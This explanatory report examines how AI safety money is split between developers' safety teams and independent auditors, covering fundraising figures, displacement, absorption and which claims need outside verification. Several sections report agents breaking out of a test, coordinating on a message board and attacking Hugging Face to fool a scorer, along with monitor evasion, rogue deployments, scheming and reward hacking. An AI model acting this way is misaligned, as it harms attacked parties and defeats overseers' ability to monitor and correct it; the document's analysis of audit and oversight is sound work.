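# How AI safety funders divide money between developers and independent auditors

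## Who pays for AI safety work, and who checks it

AI safety work aims to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, either because people misuse them or because the systems act in ways nobody intended. Much of it happens inside the few companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which are known as frontier developers, or simply developers. Other work happens in nonprofits, start-ups and government institutes, which test the developers' models and have recently begun to check what the developers say about their own conduct.

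AI safety funding can go to developers or to independent auditors. A grant or contract can add to a developer's internal safety capacity, meaning the people, computing power, tools and authority the company devotes to making its systems safe and showing that they are. The same money could instead pay outsiders to examine the company's systems.

### Inside a developer

A safety team starts work during a model's training and continues after its release. Staff measure what the model can do, and if it is good at hacking or biology, they add measures against misuse, such as making it decline certain requests from the general public. They also look for faults in its behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody assigned. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) describes a cycle of testing,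 fixing and testing again before the decision on release. If the fixes do not hold, the company can disclose the flaw or postpone the launch.

Safety work also includes monitoring AI agents, which are systems that take actions by themselves, such as running code. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI now scrutinises much more of its agents' "chain of thought", the running text in which a model reasons about a task, and monitors the tools they use more closely. Work like this needs computing power and access to unreleased models. Some of it also needs the authority to stop a launch when a team finds a flaw, which a donation does not provide.

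### Evaluation, audit and embedded evaluation

A company's accounts department and its outside auditor show the difference between doing the work and checking it. The accounts department records sales and payments, corrects mistakes and prepares the yearly statements. The auditor, who keeps no books, traces a sample of invoices, asks the bank to confirm the balance and signs an opinion on whether the statements follow the accounting rules. Lenders and shareholders, who never see the ledger, act on that opinion. Hiring more bookkeepers would not give them an independent check, nor would an audit make up for poor bookkeeping.

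An *evaluation* is a test of an AI system or of the safeguards around it. Evaluators typically give a model a series of questions or staged situations and analyse its responses. Safety teams do this constantly; an outside body that does it and reports what it finds is an independent evaluator. In the accounting comparison, the independent evaluator is the person who counts the stock in one warehouse. Even an excellent count doesn't show whether the rest of the statements are right. AI evaluations are also less reliable than stock counts. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, told NPR how hard it is to get results that mean much outside the specific settings of the test.

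An *audit* checks a developer's claims or practices against a standard so that others can rely on the result. AI mostly lacks such standards. In January 2026, AVERI proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit can support. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) describes Level 1 as covering some third-party testing with limited access, much like the outside evaluations that developers already commission. Level 4 would give enough assurance to support an international treaty. Much of what press reports call auditing is at Level 1.

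An *embedded evaluator* works inside the developer, with access to its internal systems and staff, and may run tests, audit, or do both. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), such evaluators can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about how the company builds and deploys it, and speak directly to employees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, points to banking as a precedent, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. The parallel is useful but loose, because a bank supervisor works for the state, whereas the evaluators who began working inside AI companies in late 2026 were invited by those companies.

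### The outside bodies

Seven names recur, among them METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, pronounced "meter") is a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents to find out whether developers are on track to lose control of them. Apollo Research tests whether models could work covertly against their developers' intentions, and whether existing safeguards would catch it. Transluce, a small organization, examines how developers test their own models. Under an agreement reported in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, its staff will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations, which test whether a model does what its makers intend.

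Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, and under the same set of agreements it will analyse OpenAI's models during training. It will publish what it finds, but the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so money spent on the project is closer to developer funding than auditor funding, even though outsiders do the work. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon. The UK AI Security Institute tests models for the British government. In one kind of test that OpenAI has described, the institute's staff release agents into simulated networks with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, to measure the underlying capability.

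Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, set up AVERI as a think tank to promote auditing and work out standards for it. AVERI does no audits itself, and Brundage expects accounting firms, testing companies or start-ups to do them. One large firm, the consultancy Accenture, has already entered the field through Faculty, its specialist AI business.

### What the payers want

Foundations and individual donors fund the nonprofits. METR's supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. These donors get no financial return, but they can hope for evidence published early enough for governments and the public to act on it. METR takes no money from AI companies, though they give it substantial free use of their models.

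Governments fund AI safety work in more than one way. Britain runs its own institute and is also one of METR's donors. The European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for the most capable models, buys technical help from METR on assessing loss-of-control risks. Governments need to know about threats to their own security, and they need people who can tell them whether a rule is workable.

Developers pay for their own safety teams and now for some outside evaluators. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to put at least $1 billion into evaluation capacity over five years. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly because the matter is urgent, though it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. OpenAI gives "self-confirmation" as one hazard that outside assessors guard against.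 This is a real engineering concern, because people who built a model tend to test for the failures they have already thought of. A favourable report from a respected outsider is also useful to a company that politicians are attacking.

Some investors buy shares in evaluators and expect a profit. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds benchmarks, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026. Other investors own shares in the developers. Brundage told Kahn that these investors may start to demand audits to avoid taking on risks they cannot see, especially if a developer goes public and faces shareholder lawsuits.

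Insurers have the narrowest interest in audits, and perhaps the clearest, because they need to know whether to write a policy and at what price. A company that insures businesses against interruption could require an audit of the AI those businesses depend on. So far, insurer funding is mostly a prospect, although the AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer, has donated to AVERI. Brundage said it did so because it sees the value of auditing for checking compliance with the standards it writes.

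Funders want different things from safety work. An insurer may be satisfied with a confidential pass or fail result. A foundation that pays for public warning gains nothing from an unpublished report, while a developer may benefit most from a private list of bugs.

### How the choice became pressing

METR began in 2022 as ARC Evals, the evaluation project of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. According to Business Standard, it was formed by Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and its planned independence was announced in September 2023. By then its staff had tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and some people took the staff for auditors.

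In 2024 METR's staff wrote that nobody should consider them to have "audited" either model, and called the work informal pilots or research collaborations. They had worked under non-disclosure agreements, with no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what they found. Nobody had formally expected their findings to affect a decision to release. They could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on particular tasks, which can bring out hidden abilities), and they never had access to the version that OpenAI deployed.

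Access improved after that. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI listed the British and American government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers for its o3 model, and said they had received both early versions and the final candidates. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought and written answers to a questionnaire on risk. Freedom to publish improved less. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post reporting the evaluation.

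The following month OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype, when the agents broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI's staff did not find evidence that their own agents were responsible until 20 July, and they said so publicly a day later.

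OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to analyse what had happened, and the three organisations published their findings on 26 August. The outside researchers, working from about 1,300 agent transcripts, counted some 1,200 agents that had used an improvised message board and 700 that went on to join the attack. They found that the agents could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. This corrected press accounts, which had said that the agents broke in to steal the answers to the test.

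Advocates of funding developers and advocates of funding independent auditors can both cite this episode. OpenAI's internal monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test, and an outside evaluator who had examined GPT-5.6 Sol in June could not have seen what a swarm of agents did in a private test in July. Better monitoring, and staff to act on its alerts, might have ended the attack within hours. But the public has a tested account of the agents' motives because people outside OpenAI read the transcripts, although OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July.

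On 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing the pace at which companies improve their models, the incident and AI's growing part in building its own successors. His plan began with a pledge that Anthropic would give a team of embedded third-party evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. They would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei called this the key step for making any promise to slow down verifiable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that day that OpenAI would do the same (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). Within a week, more than 100 AI researchers had insisted in a signed letter that such evaluators be "meaningfully independent".

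President Trump's administration had been wary of the groups best placed to do this work, partly because of their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement many of whose supporters favour slower AI development. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) describes the change in policy. On 29 September, Trump signed a one-page accord with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* lists its four layers, a structure familiar from corporate finance: internal controls on the models, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the reports. The accord carries no penalties and names no agency to supervise it, and the signatories left open who the auditors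 would be and what they would test.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the six companies agreed to form an internal safety-monitoring team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to aim for a first board committee review by the end of January. The auditors have no deadline to finish their work. OpenAI had announced its first embedded assessors in November, but several researchers told Boise State Public Radio that the terms fell well short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). At least one state will impose firmer obligations. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that Illinois will require independent compliance audits of the largest developers from 2028.

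### Where the next dollar should go

CNBC (2026) wrote in October that evaluators had occupied "a relatively sleepy corner" of the industry two months earlier. METR, one of the best known, had fewer than 50 full-time staff. Six companies have now promised to build up both internal and external checks by the same date, and both need the same scarce people. Auditing requires technical skill and knowledge of governance, and the few people who have both often get lucrative offers from the companies they would audit.

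A funder with one more dollar for AI safety can give it to a developer's safety team or to an outside body. The better choice depends on how much new work the dollar would produce in each place, what someone needs to verify, and who is accountable to whom.

Many safety problems need fixing far more than they need certifying. If an alarm fails to sound when agents leave their test environment, money is best spent on repairing it, and the people best placed to do that work for the developer. Other problems involve a claim that outsiders have to act on without seeing the evidence. The clearest example is a developer's promise to slow down, since a rival company or foreign government is unlikely to hold back on the developer's word alone. Hiring more internal staff can help make such a claim true, but it doesn't give outsiders a way to verify it.

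In economics, an agent is a person or organisation that acts on behalf of another, called the principal. A safety researcher's principal is their employer. An auditor's principal ought to be the public, or whoever relies on the audit, but the developer may pay the fee, control the auditor's access and approve the text of the report. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor with an unfavourable report might ask, "Is my business going to dry up?"

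## Working out what a grant would add

A grant of $1 million may produce less than $1 million of extra safety work. A developer may already have planned to pay for that work, in which case the grant frees the company's money for something else. An independent evaluator may be unable to hire fast enough to use the donations it already has, so the grant may go unspent for a year. A funder therefore estimates what the recipient would do without the money, called the baseline, and then how much the grant would add to it.

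### What the published figures cover

Frontier developers do not publish safety budgets or report their safety headcounts on a common basis. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as safety work. An engineer who stops a coding agent from deleting a customer's files is both improving the product and making it safer. The nearest public figure comes from Anthropic and Accenture, which each expect to spend an average of at least $200 million a year on evaluation capacity. That figure is a forecast and covers only evaluation, and outsiders can't tell how much of it Anthropic would have spent on testing anyway.

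Government figures are nearly as sparse. ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk* mentions $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the American government. That figure supports little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate. British spending is hard to separate out because the UK AI Security Institute both runs its own tests and gives money to METR.

There is no reliable total for philanthropy either. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe "a loose set of communities", and any total would depend on which of them it included.

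Individual organisations do disclose what they raise. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* reproduces figures from METR's tax filing for 2024. Pledges to METR appear in its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) and its list of posts, *Updates*. Two research nonprofits, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced their fundraising in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) and *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), respectively. Kahn reported what AVERI had raised by its launch.

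| Recipient | Amount | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | $13.6 million | Contributions recorded for 2024 | ProPublica |
| METR | About $17 million | Its share of a joint pledge, October 2024 | METR |
| METR | About $71 million | Commitments over six months, to August 2026 | METR |
| FAR.AI | Over $30 million | Commitments during 2025 | *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* |
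| MIRI | $3.4 million | Donations and matching money from a fundraiser with a $6 million goal | MIRI |
| AVERI | $7.5 million | Money raised by January 2026 towards a $13 million goal | Kahn |
| Vals AI | $40 million | Investment round, August 2026 | Company announcement |

METR's $71 million isn't directly comparable with its 2024 income, though it is about five times as large and was raised in half the time. The tax filing records contributions for one calendar year, while the 2026 figure adds up pledges, which donors may pay over several years. For example, in October 2024 the Audacious Project arranged about $38 million for Canary, a collaboration between METR and the research organisation RAND to build tests for dangerous capabilities. METR's share of that pledge was larger than all the contributions it recorded for the year, so at least $3.4 million of it must belong in other years'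 accounts. A funder who wants to know what METR can spend next year needs the payment schedule, which the headline figure leaves out.

The $40 million for Vals AI came from investors, but it still belongs in the baseline if Vals AI would run the test a donor is considering funding.

Adding the rows together would also mislead, because the money in several of them comes from the same few donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supports METR, MIRI and FAR.AI, and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) supports FAR.AI and AVERI. A total that combined what these funds give with what the nonprofits receive would count the same money twice.

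Because there are so few large donors, a baseline can also go out of date quickly. MIRI's December 2025 fundraiser, its first in six years, reached 57% of its goal. In April, a donor would have seen a $2.6 million shortfall. In June, MIRI announced two more gifts, including $10 million from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

### How a developer can displace a grant

Displacement is the share of a grant that replaces money the recipient would have spent anyway. In the standard account of displacement at a developer, the company divides its money between safety and capabilities, meaning work that makes its models more powerful. Safety work earns the company money by preventing accidents that would lead to lawsuits, regulation or lost customers. The first dollars go to the worst problems, and later dollars earn less, so the company keeps spending on safety until another dollar would earn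 just as much in capabilities.

Suppose a donor then pays for some of the safety work. Total safety spending rises above the level the company chose, so the company's last dollar spent on safety earns less than it would if spent on capabilities. The company moves its own money from safety to capabilities until the two returns are equal again.

Let S be total spending on safety, whoever pays, and C the spending on capabilities, with returns to the company of f(S) and g(C). The company divides its money so that the last dollar spent on each brings the same return, f′(S) = g′(C). If a grant adds one dollar to S + C, safety spending rises by g″ / (f″ + g″), where f″ and g″ measure how quickly those returns fall as spending grows. The rest, f″ / (f″ + g″), goes to capabilities and is called the displacement.

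Suppose a developer plans to spend $20 million on monitoring its agents and a donor adds $5 million. If returns on monitoring and capabilities fall equally fast, the company moves $2.5 million of its own money from monitoring to capabilities. Total monitoring spending is then $22.5 million, and displacement is 50%. If returns on capabilities barely fall, which is plausible for a company spending billions on them, it moves about $5 million, so the donor has in effect paid for capabilities.

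Displacement is limited because a company can't withdraw money it was never going to spend. If the developer had planned to spend only $1 million on monitoring, a $5 million grant would add at least $4 million, so displacement could not exceed 20%. The baseline therefore has to cover the particular piece of work, and some funders tie grants to work a developer would not otherwise do. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) gave governments similar advice before the present boom in safety spending. They suggested that public-interest funders specifically support the kinds of alignment work that reduce accidents or misuse, because alignment work also has commercial value.

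Grants to independent evaluators can cause displacement too. If a donor pays an evaluator to run a test that the developer would otherwise have bought, the developer saves the fee. If the evaluator publishes a tool that every company can use, they all save money. And if one foundation funds a project, another may decide to spend its money elsewhere, even though no developer is involved.

### The argument from two equilibria

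*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis*, a September 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes this reasoning further. An equilibrium here is a level that a system tends to return to after a disturbance. The author describes two equilibria and concludes that much safety funding, whether it goes to developers or outsiders, changes little in the long run.

One is the commercial equilibrium described above. Donor funding adds "roughly zero" to work that a company has a business reason to do, such as training models not to take harmful actions, because the company would have done it anyway. The grant could do slight harm if the company spends the savings on racing its rivals, though the author thinks this effect is minor because safety budgets are so small. The author believes the July attack on Hugging Face gave companies much stronger commercial reasons to invest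 in safety. If so, grants now displace more company spending than they did before the attack, and a grant that added new work in the spring could be redundant by now.

The author compares the other equilibrium, in awareness of risk, to a thermostat. Alarming incidents make companies, governments and the public more worried, so they put more effort into safety. That effort reduces incidents, and people then relax and do less. A donor who pays for work that prevents incidents may therefore only postpone the next scare and the response it would have provoked. This can happen even when displacement is zero, because the grant adds work at first but others do less later.

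The author concludes that warning signs are useful while AI systems are too weak to take over the world, because a large enough one might lead to a treaty. Strong controls become essential once AI systems could take over if nothing restrained them. AI control means measures that stop a model from doing serious damage even if it tries, such as monitoring its actions. The author would rather companies did not install these measures yet, and suggests that researchers develop them and keep them secret until later.

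The author would rather fund policy advocacy, or ways for countries to verify that others are keeping to an AI treaty, than ordinary safety work at developers or evaluators. Neither advocacy nor verification prevents the smaller incidents that produce warnings. The author gives ControlAI, a campaign group, and MIRI as examples, and argues that advocacy is much shorter of money than technical research. Technology companies would respond by spending more on lobbying, the author accepts, but they would probably have to spend far more than the campaigners to match them, because the public distrusts the companies.

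The argument is useful for spotting redundant grants, but several of its steps are weak. Who does the work matters, as the author concedes. Staff who care about catastrophic risk may fix a fault that others would hide to improve a safety score. An outsider may also find what insiders have missed. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic for several weeks disabled or fooled the software that monitors its agents "with modest effort". Monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. In October, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research reported finding new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring after three weeks of testing. Anthropic and OpenAI already had monitoring systems and people to run them, but their own spending had not uncovered these faults.

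The commercial model also assumes that a developer values safety by how much money it earns. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* distinguishes two situations. In one, the developer shares the funder's view of the risks but feels rushed by a competitor, so it picks the measures that remove the most risk for the least lost usefulness. A grant that makes a good measure cheaper lets it reduce risk further for the same loss of usefulness. Strengthening such a developer in any way could lead it to spend more on safety, so even displaced money would not all be lost. The forum author makes a similar allowance, saying that someone who trusts Anthropic to act for the good of humanity should count it as a benefit when the company saves money.

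In the other situation, the developer acts because employees, regulators or the public are pressing it, and it chooses whatever will satisfy them. It doesn't do useful work that would impress nobody. A grant for that work would displace very little of the company's own spending, since the company was never going to pay for it. But the company might not use the results.

The awareness argument has a larger gap, because the incidents that serve as warnings are also accidents worth preventing in themselves. Its example of a useful warning is an attack like the one on Hugging Face, except that the AIs also copy themselves out of their developer's computers and hack more data centres and cryptocurrencies before somebody contains them. Such an attack would harm the owners of those systems. A warning also doesn't guarantee a good response. So far the Hugging Face attack has helped produce an accord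 in Washington that carries no penalties.

Delaying control measures makes sense only if people can tell when AIs are about to become dangerous without them, and the author is unsure when companies should start installing them. METR's findings suggest there is little room for error. After studying internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, METR concluded that their agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, but it expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

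That report came out in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, and it shows that people can learn of a danger without an accident. Published evaluations add to awareness, unlike quiet repairs inside a company. The forum author is lukewarm about these evaluations because finding a problem early may also prevent a more dramatic warning. The author credits the attack with changing companies' incentives, so a report may be the weaker signal. Still, the awareness argument is a stronger objection to unpublished repairs than to published tests.

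It's unclear from MIRI's accounts whether policy work is short of money. The fundraiser fell well short of its goal, which fits the author's claim, but the Moskovitz gift alone then came to nearly four times the shortfall. Funders persuaded by the argument should still check a group's finances before treating it as neglected.

### When an evaluator cannot spend the money

Absorption is the share of extra money an organisation can turn into extra work. As a crude early measure, METR's filing shows that it took in $13.6 million in 2024 and spent $8.2 million, about 60%. The rest went into reserves, which are sensible for a new nonprofit to build, but a donor hoping for immediate results would have had to wait.

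By the summer of 2026, METR's growth was limited by hiring. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that the group was struggling to hire enough researchers even though it had raised substantial funding. METR had already tried paying more. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* puts its staff at about 35 and its highest advertised salary at $503,000, while nobody listed in the 2024 tax filing had received more than $275,000. METR tells applicants that its base salaries are competitive with those at the top AI labs, whereas Campos and Schiff describe a philanthropic sector that has often lost technical staff because it pays below the market. A Chinese account of the same interview, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), adds that Barnes would ideally make the team many times larger, and that governments, companies and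 even religious groups had come to METR for help.

Money still produced some growth. METR's *Progress Report* for March to June credits donors' support and strong interest from candidates for several hires, including researchers from top PhD programmes and an experienced chief operating officer. The Indian Express's *How do you measure an AI boom?* described METR as a 30-person nonprofit in April, and by October it had grown but still had fewer than 50 people. That is fast for a research group but slow relative to $71 million in six months.

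As a rough comparison, AVERI's $13 million budget goal would cover 14 staff for two years, or about $464,000 per person per year with all costs included. At that rate, METR's 35 people would cost around $16 million a year, and the new commitments would last more than four years. METR probably costs more per person because it pays high salaries and runs large experiments. Even at double AVERI's rate, the money would last over two years if METR hired no one.

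The demand for these people is growing faster than their number. In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers employee-level access, and Jacob Krell, a security consultant at Suzu Labs, complained that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* reports his view that just keeping up with the documents would take most of the team's time. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo Research is sending another six people to OpenAI for four months. That is two person-years of work on one company, covering four claims about whether its models might subvert their developers. METR is also one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, and in October and November its small staff published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report.

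Legislation could stretch independent auditors further. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports on a Massachusetts bill that would require an annual compliance audit of each covered company and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. Independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that check developers with government approval, would do the work. Irwin found too few people with the right skills to staff such a regime, and training more may take longer than its supporters expect. Nat Purser, who directs US policy at AVERI, called the work "a really intensive ask" but did not think the problem was insurmountable.

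Evaluators are also limited by their access to models. In July several told Axios that they had far less time with new models than before, in some cases days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Researchers often share a single connection to a model with other testers, and the developer caps how much they can use it. Ten more staff would have to share the same access. A donor can't fix this by giving the evaluator more money, because only the developer can lengthen the test or lift the cap.

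Money does ease other shortages. Harder tests use more computing power, which has become expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, was asked for a tougher version of a hacking test that uses unpublished software flaws. Buying one such flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A $1 million grant would cover ten to twenty flaws and require few new staff. An evaluator can therefore have little use for more salary money but a lot of use for more materials money at the same time, so a funder should ask about each separately.

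### Support that is not cash

An evaluator's fundraising totals may leave out some of its largest costs. METR takes no company money, but developers give it free tokens (the units of text by which companies meter and charge for use), which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI is likewise giving Apollo the tools and computing power for independent tests during Apollo's four months there.

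These gifts change what would happen without a grant. If a developer would supply the tokens free, a donor who pays for them only replaces the developer's contribution. If the developer withdrew them, donors would have to pay the full price or the work would shrink. Credits also can't be used to pay salaries, and they normally work only on the company's own models. Access to an unreleased model is even harder to value because the developer doesn't sell it.

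Donors can also pay for shared tools. METR has made Hawk, its software for running evaluations at large scale, available for anyone to use, and at least one government unit now has it. A small evaluator that adopts Hawk does not need to hire engineers to build its own software, so it can spend more of its next grant on testing.

### Three numbers to estimate

*Existing spending* is what everyone, including the recipient, would put into the same work during the grant period if the funder gave nothing. For a developer, the funder needs to know how many people and how much computing power are already assigned to the project. The company's total safety budget would help little, even if it were disclosed. For an evaluator, the funder needs to know how much of its pledged money will arrive during the period and is already meant for that work, plus any credits or access that developers provide.

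*Displacement* is the share of the grant that would replace this spending. Existing spending limits how large that share can be, as in the monitoring example. To estimate the actual share for a developer, a funder can ask whether the developer had approved the project before anyone offered a grant, and whether it did similar work after past incidents without outside money. For an evaluator, the funder can ask what the evaluator's other donors would do, and whether a developer would otherwise have paid for the test.

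*Absorption* is the share of a grant that the recipient could turn into work during the grant period. A funder can make a rough estimate by comparing the organisation's spending last year with its income, but the number of advertised posts it filled is a better guide. It also helps to ask who would do the work and when they could start. An evaluator that cannot answer either question may still be a good recipient of a three-year grant. Absorption can also be low at a developer, because its safety team needs the same scarce researchers.

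A funder will rarely know displacement or absorption to within ten percentage points, so it makes sense to use a range for each when dividing a budget. Overestimating how much an evaluator can absorb is usually easier to recover from than underestimating displacement at a developer. The evaluator usually still has the money and can spend it on the work once it has found the people, whereas the developer has already spent the difference on something else.

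## Deciding which claims need an outside check

Once a funder knows roughly how much work a grant would add, it next has to settle who needs to believe the result. One of the holes that METR and Redwood Research found in OpenAI's monitoring would have let agents hide hundreds of actions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI's engineers can do without that verification because they can attack the patched system themselves, but an insurer or a foreign government can't, and has only OpenAI's word that the fixes work.

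### Who has to believe it

The funder starts by listing the safety claims that a developer makes or would like to make. Each claim has to be specific enough that someone could show it to be false. For example, "no agent switched off its own monitoring between March and June" is specific enough, but "our agents are safe" is not. The funder then writes down who will act on each claim and asks whether that party can reasonably take the developer's word for it. It usually can't if the developer gains by exaggerating and the party has no way to discover the mistake before it does damage.

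A developer's managers are best placed to trust their own staff, since they can question the people who ran a test and order another. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes pressure on safety teams to narrow a test's scope or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. An outsider who reports only to the managers can help counter that pressure. Sometimes a developer only wants more people to do the work, which the Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry body for frontier developers, calls "supplementation". A funder should count work like this as internal safety capacity, even though outsiders do it.

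Customers can try a product but can't inspect the company behind it. Brundage and colleagues point out that one trusted audit would save each buyer from having to investigate separately. Without audits, a careless developer can make the same claims as a careful one and spend less. Insurers have the same problem, and some have responded by excluding AI harms from their policies.

Regulators may no longer believe the developer. When California sued OpenAI in November, Attorney General Rob Bonta said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. Given that view, the state won't rely on OpenAI's own answers to questions about its agents.

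Rival companies have the most obvious reason to doubt a developer's claims. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on a limit they would not cross until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), he would base the limit partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Pachocki published OpenAI's figures as a first step. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, a recent model scored about 0.76, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7.

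Competitors can't reproduce OpenAI's perplexity scores, because OpenAI calculated them on text from its private codebase. Comparing those scores with their own would not help much either. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that scores also vary with the training data and with how a company splits text into tokens. A shared limit would restrain companies only if someone they all trust ran the same test on each company's models. Doubling the size of OpenAI's safety team would not provide that independent test.

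Internal checks may be enough when only the developer's own engineers use a claim. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) gives the example of reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit mistakes in how its trainers score it. When this holds back a model's capabilities, the developer already wants to fix it and knows its own systems better than outsiders do. Apollo is therefore sceptical about selling outside assessments to developers as a debugging service. It thinks outsiders are most useful for finding faults that a developer has little commercial reason to look for, such as a model that performs well while hiding its aims. Funders should therefore also ask whether the developer would look for the fault itself.

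### Four claims about OpenAI's models

Apollo's assessment at OpenAI, announced in November 2026, is a good case for trying the procedure because the two organisations agreed in advance on four claims to examine. All four concern subversion, meaning that a model secretly works against its developer's intentions. OpenAI's engineers rely on these claims every time they give an agent access to their code. Customers who run the same agents also rely on them, as would any government deciding whether OpenAI can safely use its models to build their successors.

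| Claim | Main evidence | Who holds it | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Training tasks, transcripts showing what earned a reward, records of staff interventions | OpenAI | Copies of the model saved during training, the training data and the log of decisions |
| Strong tests do not elicit it | Results of evaluations and of deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour | OpenAI, though outsiders can produce their own | The model with safeguards off, its raw chain of thought and enough computing power |
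| Models have not attempted it in internal use | Logs of agents' actions, monitoring alerts, incident reports | OpenAI | Samples of logs, including logs that raised no alert, and conversations with staff |
| Reasoning behind it would be detectable | Raw chains of thought, and monitors' results on known violations | OpenAI, unless it lets outsiders run tests | The raw reasoning, the monitors and a free choice of tools for analysing them |

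An outsider who tests only the finished model may miss what happened during training. Apollo is concerned that a model could start scheming partway through training and then learn to hide it. Testing checkpoints, the copies a developer saves along the way, might catch the scheming while it is still visible. To find out whether training rewarded the scheming, the outsider has to read the data from reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model earns rewards for its responses.

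Staff decisions are evidence too. Suppose staff notice alarming passages in a model's reasoning and add examples with more pleasant reasoning to its training. Doing this once may be sensible, but doing it repeatedly may teach the model to write pleasant reasoning whatever it intends. Nobody can judge from the finished model or the data alone how far this has gone, so Apollo also wants a record of what staff saw and how they responded.

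OpenAI has published some troubling evidence about its own models. Astera's *Модель OpenAI сама добавляла инструкции об отказе от ограничений* reports 27 cases in which a research model added stray instructions to its own working summaries during training. In one, it wrote that it need not obey corporations or governments. When the task resumed, the model ignored that instruction, and OpenAI did not use the training run for the final model. Such disclosures are welcome, but outsiders can't tell from them how many similar cases the company missed or left out.

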